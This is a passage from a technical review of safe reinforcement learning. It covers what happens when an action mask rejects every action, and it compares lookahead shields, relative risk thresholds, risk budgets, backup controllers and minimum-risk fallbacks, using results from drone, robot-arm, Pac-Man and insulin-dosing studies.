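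Most predictors probably fall in between, but a little dependence has a large effect. Suppose 1 per cent of states are unfamiliar, and in those the mask rejects each safe action with probability 0.9. If the average rejection rate is still 0.1, the rate in familiar states must be about 0.092. Even if errors are independent within each kind of state, the mask rejects all five actions about once in 170 decisions, nearly 600 times as often as it would if all errors were independent. Almost all of these rejections occur in unfamiliar states.

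When one network scores every action, the risk scores are likely to rise together. The network usually turns the state into one list of features and computes every action's risk from that list. Suppose one feature responds to nearby obstacles and raises the risk of all four moves. If a polished floor reflects the ceiling lights and activates that feature, all four scores rise. Training a separate network for each action removes the shared features, but every network still receives the same misleading image. If the networks were also trained on the same recordings, none of which shows a polished floor, they are likely to make the same mistake.

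Fully masked states are more common when the mask adds uncertainty to each action's estimated risk. In an unfamiliar state, the uncertainty is high for every action, so every total can exceed the threshold even when the estimated risks are low. This caution is reasonable because the network has little evidence about such states, but the designer should expect the robot to have no allowed actions when it encounters something new.

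### Masks that look one step ahead

Even if a mask is always right about the next step, the agent can still reach a state where every action is masked. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* gives an example. Someone has asked for water and must get it within two steps, but the water is poisoned. The agent can hand over the poisoned water, spend one step swapping it for clean water, or do its own task. An action gets a grade of 1 if it causes no harm, 0.2 if the person goes without water past the deadline, and 0 if it poisons someone. The mask permits actions with a grade of at least 0.5.

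| Action | Two steps left, next step only | Two steps left, later steps included | One step left, after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the water | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do its own task | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Swap the water | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

If the agent does its own task first, nobody is harmed at that step, so a one-step mask permits it. One step later, the water is still poisoned, there is no time to both swap and serve it, and every action's grade is below 0.5. A mask that includes later steps grades the delay 0.2 in advance, because the best outcome still possible after it is a missed deadline. That mask permits only the swap. Balogh also tested an agent whose one-step mask was correct in every kind of situation, and the agent still missed a deadline it could have met.

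Theile, Bayerlein and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Recharge*, compared short-sighted and far-sighted masks on a larger task. A simulated drone had to bring every target area on a map into view. Its battery lasted at most 100 steps, so it had to return to a landing zone to recharge. They tested three masks, each stricter than the one before:

- The valid mask removes actions with no defined result, such as taking off in mid-air.
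- The immediate mask also removes moves into a no-fly zone.
- The invariant mask also removes any move that would leave too little charge to get back to a landing zone.

Suppose the drone has 10 steps of charge and needs 9 to fly back and land. Flying one cell further out would leave 9 steps of charge for a return that takes 10. The immediate mask permits the move because the next cell is clear, but the invariant mask rejects it.

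Theile and colleagues trained three agents with each mask for 120 million steps. Agents with the invariant mask learned the task early and never violated a constraint. Agents with the immediate mask solved about 90 to 95 per cent of tasks and crashed in the rest. Those with the valid mask crashed in 10 to 20 per cent of episodes and never completed a task. Without a mask, two of the three agents learned to stay on the ground, and the third flew out and did not return.

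Crashing carried a penalty of 5, and each step carried a penalty of 0.02. How well the crash penalty discouraged crashes depended on the discount factor, because the step penalties could add up to at most 2 with γ = 0.99 but could reach 20 with γ = 0.999. Raising γ during training made crashing the best strategy for agents that had not yet learned to finish the task, unless they had the invariant mask. Theile and colleagues therefore kept γ at 0.99 for the comparison.

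If the drone flies straight out with a full battery, it enters its dead end after about 50 steps, when it no longer has enough charge to return, and crashes about 50 steps later. A mask that checked the battery only one step ahead would keep permitting moves until just before the crash, then reject all of them.

### The condition that keeps the set from emptying

The invariant mask meets the same requirement that keeps verified masks from emptying, known as recursive feasibility. An action counts as safe only if every state it can lead to is safe and has at least one safe action of its own:

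m(s, a) = 1 only if every possible next state s′ is free of violations and A_safe(s′) is not empty.

Suppose the agent starts in a safe state with a permitted action and only ever takes permitted actions. It then never reaches a violation or a fully masked state, which a proof by induction shows:

1. At step 0, the state is safe and has a permitted action, by assumption.
2. Suppose the same is true at step t. The agent takes a permitted action, and by the condition every state this can lead to is safe and has a permitted action. The state at step t + 1 is one of these, so the statement is true there as well.
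3. The statement is therefore true at every step.

Krasowski and colleagues give this argument for their verified masks. They add that when episodes have a fixed length, the last state does not need a safe action, because the agent takes no action there.

The starting assumption is necessary. A mask that rejects every action meets the condition, because it never labels an action safe, but it is useless. Designers want the mask that permits the most actions while meeting the condition. Könighofer and colleagues describe how to compute it from a model. Their calculation is similar to Wang and Zhang's, but instead of shrinking sets of safe states, the program grows the set of dangerous states until there are no more to add. In their example, a delivery drone flies beside a building in the wind. The program first adds a cell next to the building, because a gust can blow the drone into the wall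 whether it moves north or east. It adds cells two and three steps from a collision later. The mask then permits only actions that cannot lead into the finished set.

An off-by-one error in the safety condition can mask every action. Theile and colleagues set the return distance at a landing zone to 1, because landing takes a step, and permit an action only if the distance afterwards is no more than the remaining charge. Taken literally, their formula masks landing when the drone hovers over a landing zone with one step of charge left, because the distance would still be 1 and the charge would be 0. Every other action fails too, so the safe action set is empty even though the drone could land safely. The drone never violated a constraint in the tests, so the program presumably makes an exception for landing.

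Some designers keep at least one action permitted by narrowing the definition of a violation. Krasowski and colleagues mention legal and passive safety, under which an unavoidable collision that someone else causes does not count against the agent. If another car is about to hit a stopped self-driving car, staying still can remain permitted, although the people inside may still get hurt.

### Why a learned mask loses the guarantee

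The induction depends on every label being correct. If a learned mask permits one action that leads to a state with no safe action, the induction fails at the next step and the proof doesn't cover any later steps. Suppose each permitted action has a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to such a state. If these chances are independent, the agent will more likely than not have reached one within 139 steps.

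False alarms also break the guarantee. A verified mask permits an action because it has already found a safe action in every possible next state. A learned mask usually scores the next state independently when the agent gets there, so it may reject every action even if it was right to permit the previous one.

Even an exact safety critic does not meet the condition, because it averages over possible outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a harmless state nine times in ten, and otherwise to a state where every action has an 80 per cent risk. The action's risk is 0.1 × 80 = 8 per cent, so it passes a threshold of 10 per cent. One time in ten, the agent then reaches a state where every action is masked, even though the critic made no error. Könighofer and colleagues use this kind of test in their probabilistic shields, and they say that the designer must define a fallback for states without a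 safe action.

### Looking several steps ahead

A mask that looks far enough ahead can reject the move into a dead end while the agent still has alternatives. Two steps are enough in the poisoned water example, but the drone's mask would have to look about 50 steps ahead. A ten-step check would detect the drone's problem about 40 steps too late.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, use lookahead to find a better route when the environment has changed since training. Dyna-Q is Q-learning with a model of the environment that supplies extra, simulated moves. Before each real move, their shield checks whether the greedy policy would stay safe for the next N steps. If it would not, the program goes through three stages:

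1. It copies the Q-values of all states that the agent could reach within N + 1 steps.
2. It simulates moves in that area, replaces any unsafe action with one from a safety controller, and updates the copied values.
3. It chooses the next move from the updated copy, and replaces that move too if it is unsafe.

The lookahead improves the route, but safety comes from the safety controller. Jin and colleagues assume that this controller exists and that each of its actions leads only to states where it has another safe action. This is recursive feasibility again, which a learned mask does not guarantee.

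In one test, an agent trained on a small grid, and then obstacles were placed across its usual path. Without a shield, it collided with them. A simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" prevented the collision but left the agent stuck. With N = 0, it moved in a loop. With N = 1, it reached the goal on routes averaging 6.2 per cent longer than the shortest possible. With N = 2, the excess fell to 4.6 per cent, but computing time rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step.

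In another grid, a closed gate blocked the usual path until the third step. The simple shield did best because the agent waited at the gate and then took the shortest route, while routes with N = 1 were 5.8 per cent longer. But if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going round would have been faster.

Moving obstacles limit how far ahead a strict check is useful. Jin and colleagues point out that an obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of their grid. A mask that had to rule out every possible collision could soon block every action.

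### Thresholds relative to the safest action

A mask can also compare each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed limit. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, permit an action if

δ · risk(a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in that state,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the four moves have risks of 12, 15, 20 and 31 per cent and δ = 0.5, the highest permitted risk is 24 per cent, so three moves pass. With δ = 1 only the safest passes, and with δ = 0 they all do. The safest action always passes, because multiplying its risk by a number no greater than 1 cannot increase it. The safe action set is therefore never empty.

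Jansen and colleagues tested this rule on versions of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while ghosts chase them. The shield calculated risks over the next ten steps, and the win rates cover 300 training games.

| Ghosts | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

The maps also grew with the number of ghosts, so differences between the rows can't be attributed to the ghosts alone. Still, Jansen and colleagues report that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon was too short to keep the player from being surrounded. The player always had a permitted move, but every move could end in capture.

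A relative threshold also does not limit the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, illustrate this with two successive choices. An agent that makes both as safely as possible has a 10 per cent chance of a violation. Taking the riskier action at only one of them raises this to 19 per cent. With δ = 0.5, the mask permits the riskier action at each choice, since 0.5 × 19 = 9.5 is below 10, but an agent that takes it both times has a 27.1 per cent chance of a violation.

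The same rule becomes extremely strict where a risk-free action exists. For any δ above 0, δ times a positive risk is more than the lowest risk, which is 0, so the mask rejects even a one-in-a-million risk. All of the test environments offered a way to avoid every risk, so the rule permitted no risky action in any of them. Heck and colleagues also tested a version that adds a fixed margin to the lowest risk instead of using a factor. In a power management task with a 1 per cent limit, this version blocked nothing, and an agent that ignored safety failed 47.9 per cent of the time, the same as without a shield.

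A fixed limit on total risk has the opposite problem. Jansen and colleagues consider permitting an action only if its risk stays below a limit even when the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards. This would guarantee the limit, but it could leave some states with no permitted action. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always enforce a limit between 0 and 1 and also permit every policy that respects it. Their shield adds risky choices one at a time, and only if the worst combination of permitted choices stays within the limit. Otherwise it permits only the safest actions, so at least one action is always permitted. With this shield, the agent that ignored safety in the power management task failed 1 per cent of the time, exactly the limit. The method needs a complete model of the environment, which designers who rely on a learned mask usually don't have.

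With a learned mask, a relative threshold handles simultaneous false alarms well. When δ = 0.5, the false-alarm scores of 35, 40, 38 and 36 per cent all pass, as they should. But the dead-end scores of 97, 99, 98 and 99 per cent also pass, so the mask filters nothing where the danger is greatest, and greedy selection takes the move with the highest Q-value. Because the set of allowed actions is never empty, the program also gets no signal to start a backup plan.

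Balogh's rule keeps that signal by applying a fixed threshold first. It permits the actions with the highest grade only if no action reaches the threshold. After the delay in the poisoned-water example, the rule therefore permits the agent to miss the deadline but not to hand over the water.

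## Falling back on a predefined backup plan

When no action passes the safety test, a backup plan hands control to behaviour that the designer fixed in advance. The test itself stays the same, whereas a threshold measured against the safest action relaxes the test so that at least one action always passes. The hospital robot, for example, might brake and stand still whenever the mask rejects every move, and resume once the mask has permitted at least one move for three continuous seconds.

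A backup plan needs a trigger, a behaviour and a condition for returning control. Without a return condition, the robot blocks the lift until someone resets it, but if the condition is too easy to meet, the robot may roll forward and brake every second.

### Checking the backup separately from the mask

Suppose the mask rejects standing still because its predicted risk is 12 per cent, above the threshold of 10 per cent. If the backup plan is to stand still because that is assumed to be safe, then either the mask has wrongly rejected a safe action or the backup is not safe.

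When the mask rules out every action, only evidence from outside it, such as a calculation of the braking distance, can show whether a backup like standing still is safe. If that evidence is good enough to rely on in an emergency, the designer can also use it to fix the label for standing still at 1 (safe), so that the safe action set is never empty. For Kalweit and colleagues' motorway agent, for example, driving straight always counted as safe.

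A rejected action can still be a reasonable backup for two reasons. First, the designer may claim only that it is the least dangerous option, and a 12 per cent risk can be the lowest available even though it fails the test. Second, the mask and the backup may be based on different assumptions about what the robot does next. Entering the narrow corridor was dangerous if the robot then drove on towards the trolley, but safe if it reversed out. A mask trained on the robot's usual driving could therefore reject a move that is safe as the first step of a more careful plan.

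### Kinds of backup plan

The simplest backup is a fixed action such as braking. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses it in a controller for many types of robot. The controller considers up to 16 short action sequences, ranks them with a learned model of risk and progress, and discards those that fail any of eight fixed checks, which cover collisions, joint limits and slopes, among other things. Engineers verify the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in which the robot is supposed to operate. One of the eight checks requires that the robot can still brake safely after the part of the sequence it is about to execute. A new type of robot needs a new verification because its stopping distance is different.

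A conventional controller can serve as the backup, computing its response from the current situation. For example, adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, could take over from a learned lane-changing agent. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a geometric controller for robot arms. At each step, the system looks for a region of joint angles around the arm's current position that is almost free of collisions. It draws 1,024 random positions from a candidate region, tests them in a simulator and cuts away the parts where it finds collisions. It repeats this up to 12 times, until a statistical test indicates with 99.5 per cent confidence that no more than 2 per cent of the region is in collision. If the test passes, the system shortens the proposed movement so that the arm stays inside the region. If the test fails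 after 12 rounds, the fallback controller moves the arm to the centre of the largest ball that fits in the region.

Beaudin and colleagues prove their guarantee only for regions that have passed the test, so it does not cover the fallback, which runs when a region has failed. Moving to the middle of a region is a sensible guess once the known collisions have been cut away, but only experiments support it.

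Another option is to finish the last plan that passed verification, which Krasowski and colleagues describe for controllers that plan several steps ahead. Suppose the robot verifies a sequence of five moves that ends in a parking bay where it can stay indefinitely, and carries out the first move. If it cannot find a new safe plan at the next step, it follows the remaining four moves until it reaches the bay or finds a new plan. The verification must account for every possible disturbance on the way, and the bay must still be free. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the safety guarantee when obstacles move, because the set of safe end positions then changes over time.

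A policy trained only for safety can serve as the backup when nobody can write down the safe behaviour, such as the series of well-timed corrections needed to balance a drone after a bad manoeuvre. The designer then has to establish how reliable the trained policy is, which is as hard as it is for a learned mask.

Finally, the robot can ask a person what to do. The person takes time to answer, so this works only if the robot has another backup, usually a safe stop, to keep it safe while it waits.

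### When control changes hands

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) use one risk threshold for switching to the safety policy and another for switching back. They first train the safety policy in simulation and freeze it. A second policy then learns to reach goals, with the safety policy ready to take over. They measure risk by predicting how many steps the safety policy would need to return the system to a calm state, such as a pole standing nearly upright and still. They average the worst 10 per cent of the predictions, and use the maximum value if they predict that the system will come too close to failure.

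In one configuration, the safety policy takes over when this estimate exceeds 70 steps for its own action. It returns control when the estimate for the task policy's action falls to 30 or below. Using two separate thresholds, a technique called hysteresis, reduces switching when the estimate fluctuates around 70. For example, suppose the estimate is the same for both actions and goes from 65 to 72, 68, 71, 66, 40 and then 28. With a single threshold of 70, control switches four times. With thresholds of 70 and 30, it switches only twice, to the safety policy at 72 and back to the task policy at 28.

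Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested the idea on a cart balancing a pole and on a simulated drone. With both thresholds at 30, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its goals. Raising both to 70 let it reach more goals but made it fail far more often. Thresholds of 70 and 30 gave the best compromise. On the drone, equal thresholds were safest, and two different thresholds made the system much less stable. The experiments did not measure how often control switched, so they do not show whether hysteresis prevented rapid switching.

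The table compares the switching rules of four systems, including Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG.

| System | Backup takes over when | Backup's behaviour | Control returns when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | No candidate passes the checks | Brake, then try to recover | A candidate passes |
| Beaudin and colleagues | No region passes the test | Move to the region's centre | A new region passes |
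| Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues | Recovery would take too long | Follow the trained safety policy | The estimate falls below a lower threshold |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | The proposed action is too risky | Follow the trained safety policy | A proposed action passes |

The rule in the first row comes closest to the case where every action is masked. RECREG's backup can take over as soon as the system rejects one proposal, even if other actions would have passed. A masked agent would choose one of those actions, so it should need its backup less often.

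This difference also limits what the 2022 benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues shows about backup plans. Action replacement earned the most reward there, but the verified systems always had a safe action left, so the result applies to replacing an unsafe action, not to escaping from a fully masked state, where a random choice among safe actions is impossible. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the safety system intervened improved training further.

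### RECREG's backup policy and its risk budget

Goodall and Belardinelli train RECREG's backup policy alongside its task policy. The backup policy receives an undiscounted penalty for every violation, so a distant violation counts as much as an immediate one. The policy with the lowest expected penalty is the one least likely ever to cause a violation.

At step *t*, the task policy proposes an action *a*, and the system applies this rule:

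execute *a* if P(violation, taking *a* now and following the backup afterwards) < εₜ,

otherwise execute the backup's action.

The system repeats the check at every step, so it needs no separate return condition. The limits εₜ form a risk budget, because their sum must not exceed ε, the total risk allowed for the episode. The designer can spread the budget in several ways:

- **Evenly.** Media Streaming allows a 4 per cent risk over 40 steps, which is 0.1 per cent per step.
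- **Over an endless task.** The formula εₜ = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²) gives limits that add up to ε however long the task lasts. With ε = 5 per cent, the limit is 3.04 per cent at the first step, 0.76 at the second and 0.03 at the tenth, so the task policy soon has very little freedom.
- **As a running balance.** The system deducts risk as the agent takes it. Suppose 5 per cent is left, and an action has a 1 per cent chance of an immediate violation and a 3 per cent chance of a later one. Deducting all 4 points would charge the later risk twice, because the system charges it again when it arises. RECREG deducts only the immediate 1 point and adjusts for the 99 per cent chance of getting through the step, which leaves about 4.04 per cent.

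Goodall and Belardinelli found an even split typically too cautious. Their Theorem 1 states that the risk over the whole episode is at most ε if the limits add up to no more than ε and the backup alone would keep the risk below ε from every starting state. The backup does not have to be perfect, and the task policy can be anything at all. The proof has two cases:

1. If the task policy never acts, the backup controls the whole episode, and its risk is below ε by assumption.
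2. Otherwise, let *t* be the last step at which the task policy acts. The check at that step showed that the risk from then on was below εₜ. The proof takes the risk before step *t* to be less than the sum of the earlier limits, so the total is below ε.

In the second case, nothing compares the backup's own action with the step limit, so the earlier limits do not cover the risk if the backup acts first. Suppose an episode lasts 40 steps and ε is 5 per cent, which gives a limit of 0.125 per cent per step when split equally. In the starting state, every action has a 4 per cent chance of an immediate violation. The backup meets the assumption, because 4 is less than 5. The system rejects the first proposal, and the backup acts at a risk of 4 per cent. If no violation occurs, the agent reaches a state where waiting is safe but a rewarding action has a 0.12 per cent risk each time. The task policy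 takes that action at all 39 remaining steps, and every proposal passes. The total risk is 8.4 per cent, which exceeds ε.

In the worst case, the total risk can approach twice the intended limit. The guarantee holds if the backup's risk from the starting state plus all the step limits is at most ε. In this example, tracking the remaining risk allowance would also prevent the problem if the backup's first move counted against it, because that would leave only about 1 per cent for the task policy.

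### How Recovery RL judges an action

RECREG builds on Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021). It also has a task policy and a separate recovery policy, but it judges actions differently. Goodall and Belardinelli describe its critic in one place as scoring the combined behaviour of the two policies, and in another as scoring the task policy. Either way, an action's score can include risks that the task policy takes later.

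In the corridor example, a critic rejects entering the corridor if it assumes the robot will keep driving. RECREG instead evaluates the risk if the backup takes over after the robot enters. The backup would reverse out, so the risk is zero and the robot may enter. If the task policy then proposes driving on, RECREG rejects that move and the backup reverses.

This makes RECREG less restrictive but more dependent on the backup. If the backup cannot actually reverse out, the robot has entered a dead end because of a wrong estimate. Recovery RL also trains its task policy as if the proposed action had been executed, whereas RECREG gives rejected actions a value of zero.

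Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that Recovery RL intervenes too often and earns less reward as a result. They show its results only in a chart, not in their tables.

### Results with RECREG

Goodall and Belardinelli tested two versions of RECREG that are not given a model of how the environment behaves. One estimates the probability of each next state from experience, and the other learns the risk directly. Each met the safety target listed in the results in five of nine tasks. In three of the four tasks where the direct version missed the target, 97.8 to 98.0 per cent of episodes were safe, against a target of 99. The paper's description of those three tasks gives a lower target of 97.5, which all three results meet.

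The clear failure was Mini Pacman, in which the player earns a reward of 1 for collecting a piece of food and must avoid a ghost. A third version, which uses the true probabilities, performed well in this game.

| How RECREG obtains the risk | Average return | Safe episodes (target 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computes it from the true probabilities | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| Learns it directly | 0.912 | 89.4% |
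| Computes it from estimated probabilities | 0.063 | 98.4% |

With the true probabilities, the agent was safe and successful, so the task allows both. The version that learned the risk directly let too many dangerous actions through. The version with estimated probabilities was much safer but hardly ever collected the food, probably because its check rejected most attempts to reach it.

Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the version with full knowledge to ProbShield, a 2025 method from the same research group. ProbShield divides the remaining risk among the possible next states, which preserves the overall limit but gives the agent a more complicated set of choices.

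| Task (safety target) | RECREG return | RECREG safe | ProbShield return | ProbShield safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming (96%) | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
| Bridge Crossing (95%) | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| Coloured grid (99%) | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Mini Pacman (99%) | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in all four tasks. Each method narrowly missed one target, possibly by chance. But ProbShield's risk limit is listed as 1 per cent for every task, although Media Streaming allows 4 per cent and Bridge Crossing 5 per cent, so it may have been needlessly cautious in those two. ProbShield also used a different learning algorithm, so the gap in reward is not due to the safety rule alone.

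For tasks with camera images, a neural network simulates 512 possible futures for each proposed action, and the backup takes over if more than about 1 per cent of them contain a violation. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG reduced the violation rate from 0.00179 to 0.00025 with no loss of score. Theorem 1 does not cover this version. An episode can last 27,000 steps, and a limit of 1 per cent at each step would add up to 270, which gives no useful bound because a probability cannot exceed 1.

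### A ladder of backups and how often it runs

Zhong and colleagues arrange their backups as a ladder with four steps:

1. **Stop.** The robot carries out the verified braking manoeuvre.
2. **Recover.** It reverses along its recent path to the last state in which some candidate passed the checks.
3. **Replan.** It generates more candidates, with more variety and a shorter horizon, and checks them again.
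4. **Escalate.** It asks a person to take over by remote control and saves its observations for later analysis.

According to the paper, the robot tries the steps in order until one succeeds. If that were literally true, the robot would never get past the first step, because braking is always available. The later steps make more sense as ways to start moving again after a stop. Braking is the only one of the robot's own manoeuvres in the sequence that is verified in advance. The path behind the robot, for example, was clear a moment ago, but someone may have stepped into it since.

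Zhong and colleagues argue that researchers should report both the collision rate and how often the fallback runs, because a robot that stops all the time is safe but useless. They tested their controller on ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 episodes for each configuration.

| Configuration | Success | Collision | Stuck | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking or checks | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
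| Checks only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Ranking and checks | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| Random choice and checks | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

Choosing at random among the candidates that passed the checks led to fewer collisions than ranking without checks, but the other measures show that it is a poor controller. Adding the learned ranking to the checks lowered the fallback rate from 11 to 8 per cent, although a difference of that size could be chance with 600 episodes. An idealised controller that always picked the candidate with the best actual outcome also had a fallback rate of 8 per cent, so the remaining fallbacks seem to come from a lack of safe candidates, which better ranking cannot fix. The results combine the four steps into one figure, so they do not show how often the first three steps failed and the robot needed a person.

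The choice of fallback can matter even when the fallback is rarely used. Beaudin and colleagues ran 200 episodes in which a simulated arm had to pick a can out of a cluttered bin. The fallback controller acted in only 4 per cent of time steps. When they replaced it with one that simply stopped the arm, the success rate fell from 66 to 44 per cent because the arm got stuck close to obstacles.

Counting every intervention equally can also be misleading. X-Safe changed the proposed action in 54 per cent of time steps, whereas RAIL, a competing safety system, intervened in 22.5 per cent. Yet the arm succeeded in 66 per cent of episodes with X-Safe and 53 per cent with RAIL. Most of X-Safe's interventions were small reductions in speed near obstacles, which disrupted the task less than a few large interventions. Without any safety system, the arm succeeded in 73 per cent of episodes but was in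 collision for 31 per cent of time steps, compared with 0.04 per cent with X-Safe.

A fallback that moves away from the obstacle can cause livelock, in which the system keeps moving without making progress. Beaudin and colleagues placed a cylinder across a real robot arm's usual path and ran 25 trials with X-Safe and 25 without. The arm hit the cylinder in every trial without X-Safe and in none with it. It completed the task in 13 trials without X-Safe and 11 with it, and successful trials took 54 seconds without X-Safe and 97 with it. The failures with X-Safe came from livelock, as the task policy pushed the arm towards the cylinder and the fallback pushed it back.

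A second threshold might not end the loop, because the task policy still tends to go the same way when it regains control. The system also has to change something before it returns control, for instance by generating different candidates, as in the third step of the ladder. It can also count its attempts and call a person after a fixed number. Beaudin and colleagues suggest training the task policy with the safety system in place, so that the policy can learn to take a different route.

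### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping at once is not always the safest backup plan. A car that brakes in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a hospital robot that stops in front of a lift blocks the people coming out. When an automated vehicle cannot continue its journey, engineers use the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" for bringing it to a stop where it poses as little danger as possible. This can mean driving on slowly to the next lay-by.

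For some machines, doing nothing leads directly to failure. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues chose their cart and drone for this reason. If the controller applies no force to the cart or the rotors, the pole falls or the drone goes out of bounds. A backup plan for such a machine has to aim for a safe state, such as a steady hover, and keep correcting until it gets there.

Designers can verify a better backup manoeuvre in advance, and this works if the verification covers the conditions in which the robot later needs it. Zhong and colleagues recorded collisions in 3 per cent of episodes even with the ranking and all eight checks. They note that their guarantee does not cover obstacles that the sensors miss, a load that lengthens the stopping distance, or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

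Learned backups have the same weakness in situations that were rare in training. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained four safety policies for the cart and used each in three runs. One policy allowed no mistakes in any run, while another allowed more than 25 in its worst run. With thresholds of 70 and 30, every mistake occurred while the safety policy was in control. The system had detected the danger but switched too late for that policy to recover. In a typical failure, the networks' risk estimates differed widely just before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had been trained on few similar states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose also switching to the backup when these estimates differ widely, so that it takes over while it can still recover.

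## Choosing among masked actions, and how that compares with a backup plan

A designer who has no backup plan, or does not trust it in the current state, can let the agent choose among the actions that the mask has rejected. The highest-value rule drops the mask for one step:

chosen action = argmax of Q(s, a) over all actions.

The minimum-risk rule uses the scores behind the mask. If p(s, a) is the predicted risk of an action,

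chosen action = argmin of p(s, a) over all actions,

where "argmin" stands for the action at which the minimum occurs. Suppose the hospital robot is in front of the opening lift, and its mask has a threshold of 10 per cent.

| Move | Q(s, a) | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| East, past the lift | 8.0 | 31% |
| North, over carpet | 7.0 | 20% |
| South, into a wall | 6.2 | 12% |
| West, away from the ward | 4.6 | 15% |

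All four moves fail the test. The highest-value rule sends the robot east past the lift, while the minimum-risk rule sends it south, where the wall keeps it in place. Going south earns 1.8 points less reward than going east, but its risk is 19 percentage points lower.

### The case for and against the highest Q-value

The highest-value rule needs no extra controller. A program that masks actions by subtracting a moderate penalty already follows this rule when every action is masked, even if the programmer didn't intend it.

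Choosing the masked action with the highest value is also best when every alarm is false and the actions are equally safe. In that case, the minimum-risk rule ranks the actions by noise in the risk estimates. If four harmless moves have estimated risks of 35, 40, 38 and 36 per cent, it picks the first, even if another is worth several points more.

In a dead end, the highest-value rule adds no harm if the same harm is certain whatever the agent does. For example, a surveying drone without enough charge to return might as well photograph more of the area if it would crash over empty ground either way.

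These arguments depend on the actions carrying equal risk, but actions can differ in risk even when the mask rejects all of them. A false alarm is the rejection of an action whose true risk is below the threshold, however far below. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the mask could wrongly reject one action with a risk of 0.1 per cent and another with a risk of 9 per cent.

When the masked actions differ in risk, the rule tends to favour the more dangerous one, because unsafe shortcuts often earn more reward. It also relies on Q-values that masking may have left untrained. Errors in those values go unnoticed as long as some other action passes the mask, because the agent then never takes a masked action.

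### Where dropping a mask is harmless

Some masks express a preference instead of a warning, and a program can safely drop these. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, built several for a car factory's paint shop. Cars arrive in mixed colours, and the agent reorders them in a buffer with several lanes to reduce the number of colour changes. At each step it either stores the next car in a lane or retrieves the front car from one. Three masks encode expert advice:

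- Greedy retrieval permits only cars of the current colour, if one is at the front of a lane.
- Fast-track permits only storing the next car in an empty lane, if it has the current colour and can come straight out again.
- Greedy storage permits only lanes in which the last car has the same colour as the next one.

When no preferred move exists, each of these masks permits every move. A separate mask still excludes invalid moves, such as retrieving from an empty lane. The preferred moves are all valid, so combining the masks still leaves the agent at least one move. At worst, dropping these preferences adds an extra colour change.

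An agent with all the masks caused about half as many colour changes as one with none when there were eight lanes of eight places each, but the masks made almost no difference with two lanes of two places each.

The same study shows that a mask can encode a wrong preference. In an inventory task, the masks kept orders either close to the quantity a standard formula recommends or at least that large. When a lost sale cost as much as storing one unit and delivery times varied, the average cost was 3.27 without a mask and 3.56 or 3.79 with one, depending on the mask. When a lost sale cost four times as much, the masks helped slightly.

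An empty set of preferred actions means the experts have no advice, while an empty set of safe actions means every action looks dangerous. A program that uses both kinds of mask should therefore keep them separate, so that dropping the advice does not also remove the safety test.

### A controller that takes the lowest predicted risk

Liu and colleagues use the minimum-risk rule in their insulin controller. The controller summarises the last 24 minutes of glucose readings and doses, including the insulin still active in the body. A network uses this summary to predict a risk ρ(a) between 0 and 1 for each possible dose.

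Five Q-functions also score each dose. If Q⁺ is the highest of the five estimates and Q⁻ the lowest, the gated value is

Q_gate(a) = (1 − ρ(a)) · Q⁺(a) + ρ(a) · Q⁻(a).

Suppose the estimates for one dose range from 4 to 10, and those for another from 8 to 9. With risks of 0.1 and 0.05, the gated values are 9.4 and 8.95, so the first dose is better. If the first dose's risk rises to 0.2, its gated value drops to 8.8, and the second dose becomes the better choice.

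The controller permits doses with a risk of at most 0.25 and chooses the one with the highest gated value. The pessimistic estimate therefore never has more than a quarter of the weight in this choice. If no dose is permitted, the controller chooses the one with the lowest ρ, regardless of the Q-values. During training, it also subtracts a multiple of the predicted risk from the reward, so the Q-functions come to assign lower values to risky doses.

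Liu and colleagues trained the controller on a simulated month for each virtual patient and tested it over the next 14 days. The table shows the percentage of time that blood sugar was in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, and the percentage of time it was below that range. PPO is a standard policy gradient algorithm, Safe-PPO is a safety-oriented version of it, and PID is a conventional feedback controller.

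| Method | Adults in range | Adults too low | Adolescents in range | Adolescents too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated controller | 82.0 | 4.2 | 71.6 | 11.2 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 65.7 | 13.8 |
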